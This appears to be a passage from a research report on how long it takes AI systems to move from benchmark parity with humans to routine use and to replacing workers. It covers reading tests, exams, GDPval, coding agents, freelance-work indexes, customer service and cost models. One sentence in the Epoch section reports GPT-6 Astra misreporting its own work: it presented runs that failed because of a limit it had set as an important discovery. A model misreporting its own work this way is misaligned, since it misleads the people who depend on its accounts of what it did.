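The March 2018 system matched the crowdworkers' wording more often than people did, but the scores imply that its inexact answers tended to be further off. An exact match has an F1 of 100%, so the average F1 of the other answers is (F1 − exact match) / (100 − exact match), which is 50% for people and 36% for the system. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that most human mismatches involved including or leaving out an unimportant phrase.

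### The human scores on SQuAD and SuperGLUE

Each test question had at least three answers from different crowdworkers. To calculate the human score, the researchers treated the second answer as a person's attempt and compared it with the others. Declerck and colleagues think this probably underestimates people, because it marks one arbitrary worker's wording against the others'. Systems also had an advantage because they could match any of the answers, including the one used as the person's attempt.

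The crowdworkers had little reason to be careful. They earned $9 an hour, and the instructions suggested answering five questions in two minutes. They also could not learn how other workers usually trimmed answers, whereas a system could learn this from tens of thousands of training questions. The lead on exact match was so small that any of these differences could account for it.

The official human score depends on the version of the test. The 2016 paper gives 77.0% for exact match and 86.8% for F1 on version 1.0, while the leaderboard gives 82.304% and 91.221% for version 1.1. Measured against the lower scores, software would have reached parity before 2018.

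In June 2018, *Know What You Don't Know* introduced SQuAD 2.0, which added more than 50,000 questions that the accompanying paragraph does not answer. Systems have to recognise these questions and decline to answer them. The best system tried at the time had an F1 of 66.3%, compared with 89.5% for people. A program that declined every question would have scored 48.9%. The researchers measured human performance more carefully this time, collecting nearly five answers per question on average and taking the majority answer. Software passed the new human score by 0.02 points on 20 March 2019.

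By 2021 the best systems outscored people by 8.3 points of exact match on SQuAD 1.1 and by 4.1 on SQuAD 2.0. The larger lead on SQuAD 1.1, the older test, could mean that its human score was too low, although the two tests also differ in difficulty.

AI systems took a little longer to match the human score on SuperGLUE, the suite of language tests whose uneven human baselines Declerck and colleagues criticised. Its creators released it in May 2019 with an average human score of 89.8. Stanford HAI's *The AI Index 2021 Report* (2021) lists a Microsoft model with 90.3. Results differed widely across the ten tests. At least one of the five best systems that Declerck and colleagues examined beat people on six tests, in one case by 7.8 points. People still did better at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and they were perfect at working out whom a pronoun refers to.

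Some of the official benchmark answers are wrong. One SuperGLUE passage says that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the official answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel is yes. Because a careful reader would answer no, a system that has learned patterns in the labels may score higher on this question.

### Question answering in search engines

When Alibaba announced its result, its chief scientist for language, Luo Si, told reporters that machines could now answer questions such as "what causes rain" with high accuracy. He expected gradual use in customer service, museum guides and replies to patients' medical questions. The test differed greatly from these uses. SQuAD's own question about rain has the answer "gravity", which would be little help to someone who asks a search engine what causes rain and wants to know how clouds form and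 why droplets grow.

Since January 2014, Google had answered some searches with a passage quoted from a web page, shown in a box at the top of the results. This is close to the task in SQuAD, except that the search engine must also find the page. Ahrefs, a company that sells search data, found such boxes in about 12% of the searches it examined in 2017.

| Product | Launch | Lag from the January 2018 claim |
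|---|---|---|
| Google's answer boxes | January 2014 | −4 years |
| BERT in Google Search | October 2019 | 1.8 years |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | 4.9 years |
| Microsoft's Bing with written AI answers | February 2023 | 5.1 years |
| Google's AI Overviews (summaries above search results) | May 2024 | 6.3 years |

Google began using BERT in search about a year after the model beat people on SQuAD. It used BERT to interpret queries and to choose passages for the answer boxes. In the query "Brazil traveler to USA", for example, BERT helped the search engine use the word "to" to determine the direction of travel. Google said at launch that BERT affected one in ten English-language searches in the United States, and a year later that it was using BERT for almost every English query. Stanford HAI reports that Microsoft also put BERT into Bing in 2019. Both companies were improving a product that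 already had users, so BERT reached a mass public almost immediately, though few of those users would have known that anything had changed.

AI Overviews spread just as fast. Google reported a billion monthly users in October 2024 and two billion in July 2025, about a third of everyone online. If use by a third of people online counts as routine, the lag from the SQuAD claim was 7.5 years. However, Google shows the summaries automatically, so the count includes people who scroll past them.

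The summaries also made a kind of error that SQuAD does not test for. Shortly after the US launch, one advised people to add glue to pizza sauce, apparently because of an old joke on the discussion site Reddit. SQuAD gives a system the relevant paragraph from Wikipedia, so the system never has to decide whether to trust its source.

### ChatGPT's low score on SQuAD 2.0

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within a year it had about 100 million weekly users. In the paper *ChatGPT*, Kocoń, Cichecki and colleagues (2023) gave it 1,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0. Its F1 was 69.2%, compared with 90.8% for the best specialised system and 89.5% for humans. Software had first passed the human score almost four years earlier. Declerck and colleagues left ChatGPT out of their study of superhuman performance because of its poor scores on reading tests.

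Most of the shortfall came from questions that had no answer. ChatGPT recognised only 76 of the 300 in the sample. SQuAD 2.0 gives no credit for answering such a question, so the other 224 lowered its score by 22.4 points. Its average F1 on the 700 answerable questions was therefore (1,000 × 69.2 − 76 × 100) / 700, or about 88%, which is only three points below the human score on SQuAD 1.1, where every question has an answer. Almost half of the questions in the official test have no answer, compared with 30% in the sample, so the same performance there would have scored about 57%.

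The form of the answers also affected scores. Kocoń and colleagues had to tidy up a quarter of ChatGPT's replies by hand before they could score them. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) tested the model behind ChatGPT on SQuAD 1.1 without giving it any examples and reported an F1 of about 55%. An older OpenAI model, built mainly for writing code, scored about 84%. A likely reason is that a chatbot tends to answer in sentences. If the correct answer is "gravity" and the model replies "Precipitation falls because of gravity", only one of its five words matches, so the reply's F1 is 33%, although a person would call it correct and might prefer it.

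SQuAD therefore measured a narrower ability than reading. It tested whether a system could pick out the same few words from a supplied paragraph as crowdworkers would. Specialised systems trained on thousands of SQuAD questions were extremely good at this. ChatGPT's users, however, asked questions without supplying a paragraph, followed up when an answer was unclear, and requested letters, summaries and computer code.

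OpenAI had evidence of this demand before ChatGPT. Kocoń and colleagues cite the company's finding that only 18% of the use of its GPT-3 model resembled the tasks in standard language benchmarks. Users also strongly preferred InstructGPT, a version trained on human feedback, even though it scored below specialised systems on those benchmarks.

Customers probably valued breadth more than a high score on any one test. Kocoń and colleagues tried ChatGPT on 25 tasks, including spotting spam, solving school mathematics problems and detecting sarcasm. It did worse than the best specialised system on every task, averaging 56.5% against 73.7%. But a customer who wanted the higher scores would have needed a separate system for almost every task and someone to install them, while ChatGPT did all 25 through one text box.

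ChatGPT's low score on SQuAD 2.0 reflected a real weakness. Its tendency to answer even when a text did not contain the answer became one of its best-known faults. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers who had filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. This weakness did not stop people from using ChatGPT for work in which they could check the answer or did not need one.

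## Language models in professional work, 2022 to 2026

People were using ChatGPT for work before anyone had shown that a language model could match professionals. GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, had offered a coding assistant since 2021. Most claims that a model matched professionals at their work came between March 2023 and December 2025, usually about a new version of a product that people could already use.

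| Benchmark | Date of claim | System's score | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bar exam | March 2023 | About the 90th percentile (GPT-4) | People who sat the exam |
| MMLU | December 2023 | 90.0% (Gemini Ultra) | 89.8%, an estimate |
| GPQA Diamond | September 2024 | 78% (o1) | 70%, from experts with PhDs |
| GDPval | December 2025 | 71% wins or ties (GPT-5.2) | Finished work by professionals |

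### Exams and multiple-choice questions

An exam has a human baseline because thousands of people have taken it. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model scored around the 90th percentile on a simulated version of the bar exam that US law graduates take to become lawyers. The model behind the original ChatGPT had scored around the 10th percentile.

GPT-4's percentile on the bar exam depends on who it is compared with. In 2024 the researcher Eric Martínez pointed out that the figure of 90 seemed to come from a February sitting, which many people take because they failed the previous July. Compared with July candidates, GPT-4 was at or below the 69th percentile. Compared only with those who passed, it was around the 48th overall and the 15th on the essays, the part of the exam closest to a lawyer's daily work. This last comparison is the most relevant to hiring,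 because a law firm can only employ people as lawyers if they have passed.

MMLU has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to professional medicine. Its creators estimated the expert score of 89.8% from top candidates' marks in real exams, and guessed where they had no such marks. No group of experts sat the whole test. Google's Gemini Ultra passed the estimate by about 0.2 points in December 2023, using a method that drew 32 answers to each question. With the usual method it scored 83.7%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that 6.5% of MMLU's questions have errors in their official answers, far more than Gemini's margin over the expert estimate.

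GPQA is a set of difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry written by specialists. Other experts, who had or were studying for PhDs in the same field, answered 65% correctly, or 74% if mistakes they later recognised are left out. The best model in late 2023 scored 39%. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that its o1 model had scored 78% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, compared with about 70% for experts OpenAI had recruited.

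The original experts had scored about 81% on the same subset, but that score is too high because the questions were chosen partly for having been answered correctly by those experts. Even against that score, parity came just three months later, when OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7%. The choice of baseline has much less effect on the date of parity when systems improve this quickly. On ImageNet, a stronger human baseline had delayed parity by five years.

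Other claims had weaker human baselines. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2025 test by Microsoft-affiliated researchers on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The AI system diagnosed up to 85.5% correctly, while 21 doctors averaged 20%. The doctors were generalists who could not use a search engine or consult a colleague, though they would have done so with a real patient.

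### GDPval and finished pieces of work

OpenAI built the benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) from the kind of work people deliver to clients and managers, such as reports, spreadsheets and slides, rather than from multiple-choice questions. It contains 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations, including nursing, law and financial analysis. The professionals who wrote the tasks had 14 years of experience on average, and each task took about seven hours to complete.

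The main results use 220 of the tasks. Other professionals in the same occupation read the request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took over an hour. Every model did each task three times, and three people graded each attempt, which gives 1,980 comparisons per model. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with the human professional.

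A score of 50% on this measure is slightly short of parity, because ties count in the model's favour. If a tenth of comparisons were ties, two equally good professionals would each win or tie 55% of the time. In December 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.2, which it called its first model at or above expert level, had scored 70.9%. A model equal to the professionals would get that score only if about 42% of comparisons were ties. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) puts the top score at 74% by February 2026.

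Two human graders agreed only 71% of the time, so the judgements are partly a matter of taste. Some graders could probably guess which work came from a model, because OpenAI's models often used long dashes and work from Elon Musk's Grok occasionally included the model's name. Margondai and colleagues give the result less weight because OpenAI was grading its own products. This is reasonable, although OpenAI's first report ranked a competitor's model above all of its own.

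The larger limitation is that each request includes everything the worker needs to know, with no client to question or colleague to persuade. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when given less context. Brand and Burnham expect systems with higher scores to be more useful, but they consider the tasks too self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could do a whole job.

### Coding assistants

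In June 2021, GitHub released a preview of Copilot, an assistant that suggested the next few lines of code as a programmer typed. In February 2022, DeepMind reported that its AlphaCode system ranked within the top 54% of entrants in simulated programming contests, roughly level with the median entrant. GitHub began selling Copilot that June. As in voice search, users could see a bad result immediately and ignore it.

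By May 2024, 62% of respondents to an annual survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, were using AI tools in their work, up from 44% a year earlier. If 62% counts as routine use, the lag from AlphaCode was 2.3 years. The share among all programmers was perhaps lower, because people who answer the survey may be keener on new tools.

Contest puzzles are short and self-contained, but SWE-bench, introduced in 2023, uses 2,294 real problem reports from 12 open-source projects. To solve one, a system has to change the project's code so that hidden tests pass. At first, the best model solved about 2%. According to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 solved 95.5% of SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of the tasks, and 80.3% of the harder SWE-bench Pro.

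Some of this improvement may come from models having memorised parts of the projects' code. Margondai and colleagues cite evidence that models can locate the faulty file from the problem report alone much more often in SWE-bench's projects than in others. SWE-bench also has no measured human baseline. People had solved every task, but nobody tested a group of programmers under the same conditions as the models, so even a score of 95.5% does not show that a model matches human programmers.

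Scores are lower again on newer benchmarks. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* page lists the best scores in November 2026 as 64.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, and 39.3% on Senior SWE-bench, a set of tasks meant for senior engineers.

### METR's trial with experienced developers

METR, a non-profit that studies the abilities of AI systems, ran a randomised trial between February and June 2025 to measure whether AI coding tools save time in ordinary work. It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The projects were large, with about 1.1 million lines of code each, and had strict quality standards.

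The developers listed 246 real tasks that they wanted to do, each about two hours long, and predicted how long they would take with and without AI. The equivalent of a coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used a code editor called Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers measured the change in time as

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

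so a value of −50% would mean that AI halved the time. The result was +19%. A task that took 100 minutes without AI would have taken 119 with it.

| | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The margin of error ran from about 2% to 39%, so the slowdown may have been small, but these developers very probably did not save anything like 20%. Their belief that they had matters just as much, because surveys and companies' internal figures often depend on such estimates. The result may not apply to other programmers. The participants knew their projects extremely well, which left less for AI to contribute, and only 44% had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues said that later models might speed up even these developers.

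METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. In February 2026 it reported that returning developers took about 18% less time when they could use AI and new recruits about 4% less, although both margins of error included no change. By then many developers were leaving tasks they were unwilling to do without AI out of the experiment. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the trial may have understated the benefit. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) notes that METR called the evidence "very weak". The first trial found a slowdown and the second a speed-up for returning developers, but the review describes their result as essentially unchanged, apparently because the two figures are similar in size.

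Programmers had adopted the tools widely before a good experiment could show that they saved experienced developers time. By late 2025 the developers were reluctant to work without AI, but this is better evidence that the tools had become routine than that they were efficient.

### Coding agents in late 2026

By 2026 many programmers were handing over whole tasks to agents, systems that read a project, change its files, run tests and correct their own mistakes. In September, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested 17 models on 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, a popular system for building websites. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs and solved 20 of the 21 tasks at least once. Its runs took a median of 5.4 minutes and cost about $1.20 each.

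Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) called OpenAI's new model a "fully capable" AI engineer that could build, run and debug entire systems. The newsletter had early access to the model and wrote about it enthusiastically, so its account is better evidence of what the model could do at its best than of how often it succeeded.

Companies now put new models into products almost immediately. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the makers of the coding agent Devin added the model on the day it launched. By contrast, Microsoft's 2018 translation research took 15 months to become the default in its product.

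Getting the code into a finished product still takes human work. *Vibe Coding* cites data from Faros AI, which tracked 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still getting more done, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster than their output. As with translation and transcription, AI has not fully replaced the human if a programmer has to read every line before the company can use the code.

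### The Remote Labor Index

Freelance projects are closer to whole jobs, because a client gives a brief and pays for the finished result. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought samples of past work from freelancers on the platform Upwork and added some from elsewhere. They kept the 240 suitable projects, including architectural plans, animated advertisements, product designs and data analysis. The projects had taken people a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5, and cost $633 on average.

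In Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, three evaluators compare an AI agent's work on each project with a professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. When the index was released in October 2025, the best agent's rate was 2.5%, or six projects. Common faults included amateurish quality, missing parts and files that would not open.

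In June 2026 Human Resources Director's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* reported that the rate had "barely moved". Within weeks it had nearly quadrupled. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives these scores:

| System | Automation rate | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|
| Best at release, October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
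| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* had earlier reported a figure of 16.1% for Fable 5, based on the 218 projects evaluated before the US government restricted access to the model. Some of the later improvement came from the test conditions. Agents could at first spend at most $30 per project, but Fable 5 could spend up to $150 and worked on a computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent also criticised its work and sent it back for changes. These conditions are a fairer test of what a firm could achieve with the model, but they exaggerate the change between models.

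Human judges were still necessary. An automated judge that had been accurate on older models gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, nearly three times the score from human judges. In one project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator. The 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen, but a judge could see this only by opening the 3D file.

Projects that take people longer were not harder for the agents. The agents could not do some work that takes a professional little time, such as transcribing music, but they finished some coding and digital art in minutes that would have taken a person hours. Tests of AI research tasks had suggested otherwise. In one cited by Margondai and colleagues, agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32.

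The index's human baseline is demanding because the professional's own work counts as a pass by definition, while a second competent freelancer with the same brief would presumably fail on some projects. An AI could therefore match a typical freelancer with an automation rate below 100%, though 15.8% is surely well below parity. These scores predate Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both released around the beginning of September 2026. The index also leaves out work that needs discussion with a client, such as tutoring and customer service, so even a perfect score would not show that AI can do all freelance work.

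Demand for freelancers changed but did not collapse. *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study by OpenAI with Upwork, found that clients were asking for different services and new combinations of skills, and that projects involving AI had larger budgets, but both companies have an interest in that conclusion.

### The Berkeley benchmark and Epoch's own work

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, released a broader test, *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), in June 2026. Yiyou Sun told FrontierNews.ai that they wanted to check predictions that AI agents would surpass people in almost all jobs in 2026 or 2027 (PYMNTS, *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*). More than 250 professionals in 55 fields submitted projects for the test that they had already completed, often over days or weeks. One task is to lay out a circuit board, and another is to put a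 running cheetah into footage of a different race.

The agent works on a remote computer with the software a professional would use. A program compares the result with a hidden reference, so the test needs no human judge. This makes it cheaper to repeat than the Remote Labor Index, but excludes work whose quality a program cannot check. The researchers rejected "design an RPG game with monsters", for example, in favor of reproducing an existing game. They keep about 90% of the tasks private so that developers cannot train on them.

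UCLA Faculty Association's *No Grade Inflation at Berkeley for AI* (2026) reports initial overall pass rates of 24% for GPT-5.5 and 22% for Claude Fable 5. The average system passed fewer than 1% of the hardest tasks. According to Snorkel AI, the best systems had passed more than 40% by late November on a new version of the test with 122 public tasks.

| System | Tasks passed completely | Score with partial credit |
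|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 45.9% | 77.4% |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | 43.4% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 71.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | 48.4% |

The four leaders are within four tasks of each other, so their order means little. The new version also has different tasks, so the rise since June may not be entirely due to better systems. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra did the same 122 tasks, and the newer model passed 15 more.

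Sun and colleagues argue that better benchmarks will help close the gap between test scores and economic effects, citing ImageNet as a case where deployment followed benchmark progress. However, photo search arrived well before models matched human accuracy. If professional work follows the same pattern, firms will start using agents for selected tasks long before benchmark scores approach 100%.

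*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a small-scale test at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Models did some of the group's regular work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and were graded by the standards used for staff. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Every piece of work would have needed revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as an important discovery about the models it was testing.

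The researchers had removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that task. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, met the standard for employees.

### Customer service

Customer support departments began using language models before ChatGPT was released. In a study of more than 5,000 agents at one software company, economists found that a GPT-3-based assistant that suggested replies during text chats raised the number of problems solved per hour by 14%. The least experienced agents gained the most. The company kept a person in every conversation, so the assistant could be useful without handling chats on its own.

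Replacing the agents was harder. In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna said that its OpenAI-based assistant had handled two thirds of customer chats in its first month, the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive said that focusing on cost had lowered quality, and the company began hiring customer service staff again. Klarna kept using the assistant, so AI had still replaced agents in many simple chats. Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 jobs in July 2025 after introducing a voice bot, then reversed the decision a month later and apologised.

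*Where will call center workers go*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that a call costs $2 to $10 when a person handles it and a few cents when AI does. It attributes the slow adoption of AI mainly to the technology's remaining faults and customers' preference for talking to people.

Call centre employment has begun to fall slowly. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, estimates that the world's call centres employed 5.3% fewer people than at their peak in December 2023. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the last eight were lower than a year earlier, and the most recent drop was the steepest. The decline began in high-income countries.

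Revelio Labs' best evidence that AI contributed to the decline in call-centre jobs comes from middle-income countries. Call-centre employment there followed other office work closely until ChatGPT's launch, then stalled or fell while other office work continued to grow. This makes a general economic slowdown an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out causes specific to call centres, such as better company websites or overhiring during the pandemic. Even if AI caused the whole decline, it would have eliminated only slightly more than 5% of the jobs.

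US figures are similar. Contact Center Pipeline (2026) reports that the number of customer service representatives fell 3.7%, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000. American contact centres lose between 30% and 45% of their staff each year and have to hire more than 750,000 replacements. Firms can therefore cut jobs gradually by leaving some vacancies unfilled, which attracts less attention than layoffs and is less likely to end in a public reversal. Revelio Labs found that half of the departing workers who moved to new jobs in middle-income countries went into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay, while only 10.8% reached better-paid technical or customer success roles.

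The Philippines has so far been an exception. *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the country's outsourcing industry was still growing, with about 1.9 million workers in 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had predicted that customer support jobs would be "totally gone" (Sellers, 2026, *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*). But the outsourcing industry also includes software and back-office work, so it could grow while its call centres shrank.

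AI may also be moving some jobs to countries with lower wages before it replaces them. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that labour is easier to trade across borders when language is less of an obstacle. An earlier study found that machine translation of eBay listings raised exports on the site by 17.5%. If the same happens in customer service, employment could rise in Manila and fall in Manchester as work moves between them, and neither change alone would show how much work AI had replaced.

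### Adoption figures

The share of people or firms using generative AI depends heavily on the definition of use. The best-known US estimates come from the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who survey people aged 18 to 64.

| Definition | Share | Group and date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses generative AI at all | 39% | US adults aged 18–64, August 2024 |
| Uses generative AI at all | 55% | US adults aged 18–64, August 2025 |
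| Used it for work in the past week | 23% | US workers, late 2024 |
| Does at least some work with AI | 21% | US workers, late 2025 |
| Firm uses any kind of AI | 20% | EU firms with at least 10 employees, 2025 |
| Hours in which workers used generative AI | 5.7% | All US work hours, August 2025 |

The first two rows exaggerate the growth, because the economists later revised their 2024 estimate to about 45%. The fourth row is from Pew Research Center, which found 16% a year earlier, as Margondai and colleagues report. Pew's figure in the fourth row is lower than the economists' weekly figure from 2024, so evidently the surveys reach different people, or people understand the questions differently.

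Surveys of firms are just as sensitive to wording. The US Census Bureau found that 3.7% of firms were using AI to produce goods or services in September 2023 and around 10% two years later. When it began asking about use in any part of the business in late 2025, the share rose almost immediately to about 17%. Under both questions, a firm with one user counts the same as a firm where everybody uses AI. Both also cover all AI, including systems that don't process language.

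The share of work hours spent using AI is the best of these measures for judging how much AI has changed work, and it is by far the lowest. A low share means that few people use AI for much of their day, but it does not measure how much work AI does alone. When a company hands a task over to AI completely, nobody spends any hours on it for the survey to count.

### Lags to the three stages

In the table below, the first product is the Copilot preview for AlphaCode's claim and ChatGPT for all the others. Routine use means that 23% of US workers used generative AI for work in a given week or, for AlphaCode, that 62% of surveyed programmers used AI tools. The last column gives minimum lags, measured to December 2026.

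| Parity claim | First product | Routine use | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode, February 2022 | −0.6 years | 2.3 years | At least 4.8 years |
| Bar exam, March 2023 | −0.3 years | About 1.7 years | At least 3.7 years |
| MMLU, December 2023 | −1 year | About 0.9 years | At least 3 years |
| GPQA, September 2024 | −1.8 years | About 0.2 years | At least 2.2 years |
| GDPval, December 2025 | −3 years | About −1.1 years | At least 1 year |

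The lags get shorter down the table because the claims were made later, not because companies or workers moved faster. The lags in the last four rows end at the same two events, ChatGPT's launch and its use at work passing 23%, so treating those rows as separate cases would count the spread of one technology four times.

GDPval is the closest of these benchmarks to paid work, and by its standard both the first product and routine use came before parity. Only substitution is left to forecast, and a minimum lag of one year gives little indication of how long it will take. On the Remote Labor Index, a stricter standard, the best published agent still failed 84% of the projects, so there is no parity claim from which to measure a lag.

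## How errors, unfamiliar data and cost lengthen the lag

Companies have sold AI transcription, translation and medical image reading for years, but people still check or redo much of the work in all three fields. This is partly because a firm that considers replacing a person with a machine has to compare the cost of each one's mistakes, as well as the person's pay and the machine's running costs.

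### A rule for replacing a person

Suppose a firm handles many similar items, such as delivery forms. A machine is the cheaper choice when

m + F/N + e_m·D < h + e_h·D

Here m is the machine's cost per item, h is the person's cost per item, and F is the set-up cost, which the firm spreads over N items. The machine gets a share e_m of the items wrong in use, the person gets a share e_h wrong, and each error does damage D.

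At true parity e_m equals e_h, so the error terms cancel and the rule becomes m + F/N < h. The damage an error does no longer affects the decision, and a hospital would decide on cost alone, as a photo app would. Software usually costs far less to run than a person's wage, so a machine at true parity should replace people as soon as the set-up cost is low enough. If it doesn't replace them, the machine may make more errors in use than it did on the benchmark, its errors may be of a worse kind, or the set-up cost may be too high for the number of items. Something outside the rule, such as a regulation, may also be the cause.

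In a hypothetical example, a clerk costs $1 per form and misreads 5% of forms. Software costs $0.02 per form, with no set-up cost. It has just matched the clerk's error rate on a benchmark, but it misreads 12% of forms in actual use. That rate falls by a fifth each year. If each misread form costs D dollars, the software becomes cheaper overall once its error rate in use is below 0.05 + 0.98/D.

| Damage per error | Clerk's cost per form, with errors | Software's cost at first, with errors | Error rate at which software wins | Lag |
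|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1.05 | $0.14 | Any | None |
| $20 | $2.00 | $2.42 | 9.9% | 0.9 years |
| $200 | $11.00 | $24.02 | 5.5% | 3.5 years |

The same parity claim therefore leads to three different lags, even with the same software and clerk. The lag in this example cannot exceed 3.9 years, however large the damage, because by then the software matches the clerk's error rate in use. The speed of improvement matters more. If the error rate fell by a tenth each year, the firm with $200 errors would wait 7.4 years.

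The rule assumes that the firm already pays someone to do the work. If nobody is paid to do it, as with holiday photographs and home videos, the right-hand side is only the loss from leaving the work undone, so a much less accurate product can be worth launching.

The rule also uses the same cost per error for people and software. Suppose a clerk's typical error costs $200, but the software's costs $400 because it sometimes invents a plausible address. The software's error rate then has to fall to 2.7%, about half the clerk's, and the lag grows from 3.5 to 6.6 years.

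Most benchmarks do not measure this problem because, like word error rate, they count all errors alike. *The benchmark trap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar mismatch in weather forecasting, where researchers score models against a standard weather dataset and not by the losses that bad forecasts cause utilities.

### Adding a human reviewer

A firm can also have a person check the machine's work. If each check costs r and catches a share c of the errors, the machine with a reviewer beats an unchecked person when

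m + F/N + r + (1 − c)·e_m·D < h + e_h·D

Suppose a check costs $0.30 and catches three quarters of the errors. If each error does $20 of damage, the software and its reviewer cost $0.92 per form, compared with $2.00 for the clerk, so the firm can switch immediately instead of waiting 0.9 years.

However, the firm will keep the reviewer as long as catching errors saves more than the $0.30 it costs. This remains true until the software's error rate falls to 2%, which takes eight years. Review therefore lets firms use the software sooner but delays its replacement of people, because a person keeps checking every form long after the software alone could have beaten the clerk. Translation and transcription have followed this pattern.

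If each error caused $200 of damage, the firm would have good reason to check the clerk's work too. A clerk and a reviewer cost $3.80 per form, less than the $6.32 for software and a reviewer. The software would become the cheaper option after 2.4 years. Breast screening in Europe is a real example, because AI often has to compete with two radiologists.

In the example, the reviewer eventually becomes unnecessary because the software improves at no cost to the firm. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, instead assume that firms must pay for accuracy. Going from good to near-perfect accuracy can cost many times as much as reaching good accuracy, because each improvement takes more data and computing than the last. A firm will often do best to stop early and leave the remaining work to people. Li and colleagues argue that this division of labour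 may be permanent. Their argument is strongest for a firm that trains its own system. A firm that rents a general model gets many improvements without paying to develop them, and Li and colleagues find that a system shared by many firms would usually automate most of the task.

### Why errors rise in use

The software in the example had an error rate of 5% on the benchmark and 12% in use. Distribution shift can produce such a gap even if the software reads each kind of form as accurately as it did on the test. Suppose it misreads 2% of neat forms and 32% of smudged ones, while clerks misread 5% of each. If a tenth of the benchmark forms are smudged, the software's error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32% = 5%, the same as the clerks'. If a third of the firm's own forms are smudged, the software's error rate on them is 12% overall, while the clerks' is still 5%.

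For any number of item types, the gap is

error in use − test error = Σ (u_i − w_i)·e_i

where u_i is the share of type i in use, w_i is its share in the test and e_i is the system's error rate on it. The gap is positive when the types that are more common in use are also the ones the system handles badly. It can be negative too. When Google launched photo search with only the classes its network recognised best, it was choosing a mix of items on which its software would do better than on ImageNet.

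The rate of each type of error can also change when a system meets unfamiliar data. A network may have learned a clue that works only in its original data. This happened with the pneumonia detectors that lost accuracy at new hospitals, but apparently not with the speech systems that had trained on the voices of Switchboard's test speakers. Unfamiliar data can make people less accurate too, but the labellers in the ImageNet retest lost much less accuracy than the systems did.

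Shift can continue after launch, as products, cameras and customers change. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) allows for this in its model of automation costs, which assumes that firms retrain each system once a year. A firm can lower e_m by collecting its own examples for retraining, but this adds to the system's cost.

A firm can often measure the gap cheaply before it commits. If it labelled 400 of its own forms and ran the software on them, a 12% error rate would produce about 48 misread forms and a 5% rate about 20, a difference too large to blame on chance. A small sample may still miss rare types of item, which is a serious weakness if errors on those items do the most damage.

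### A model of uneven reliability

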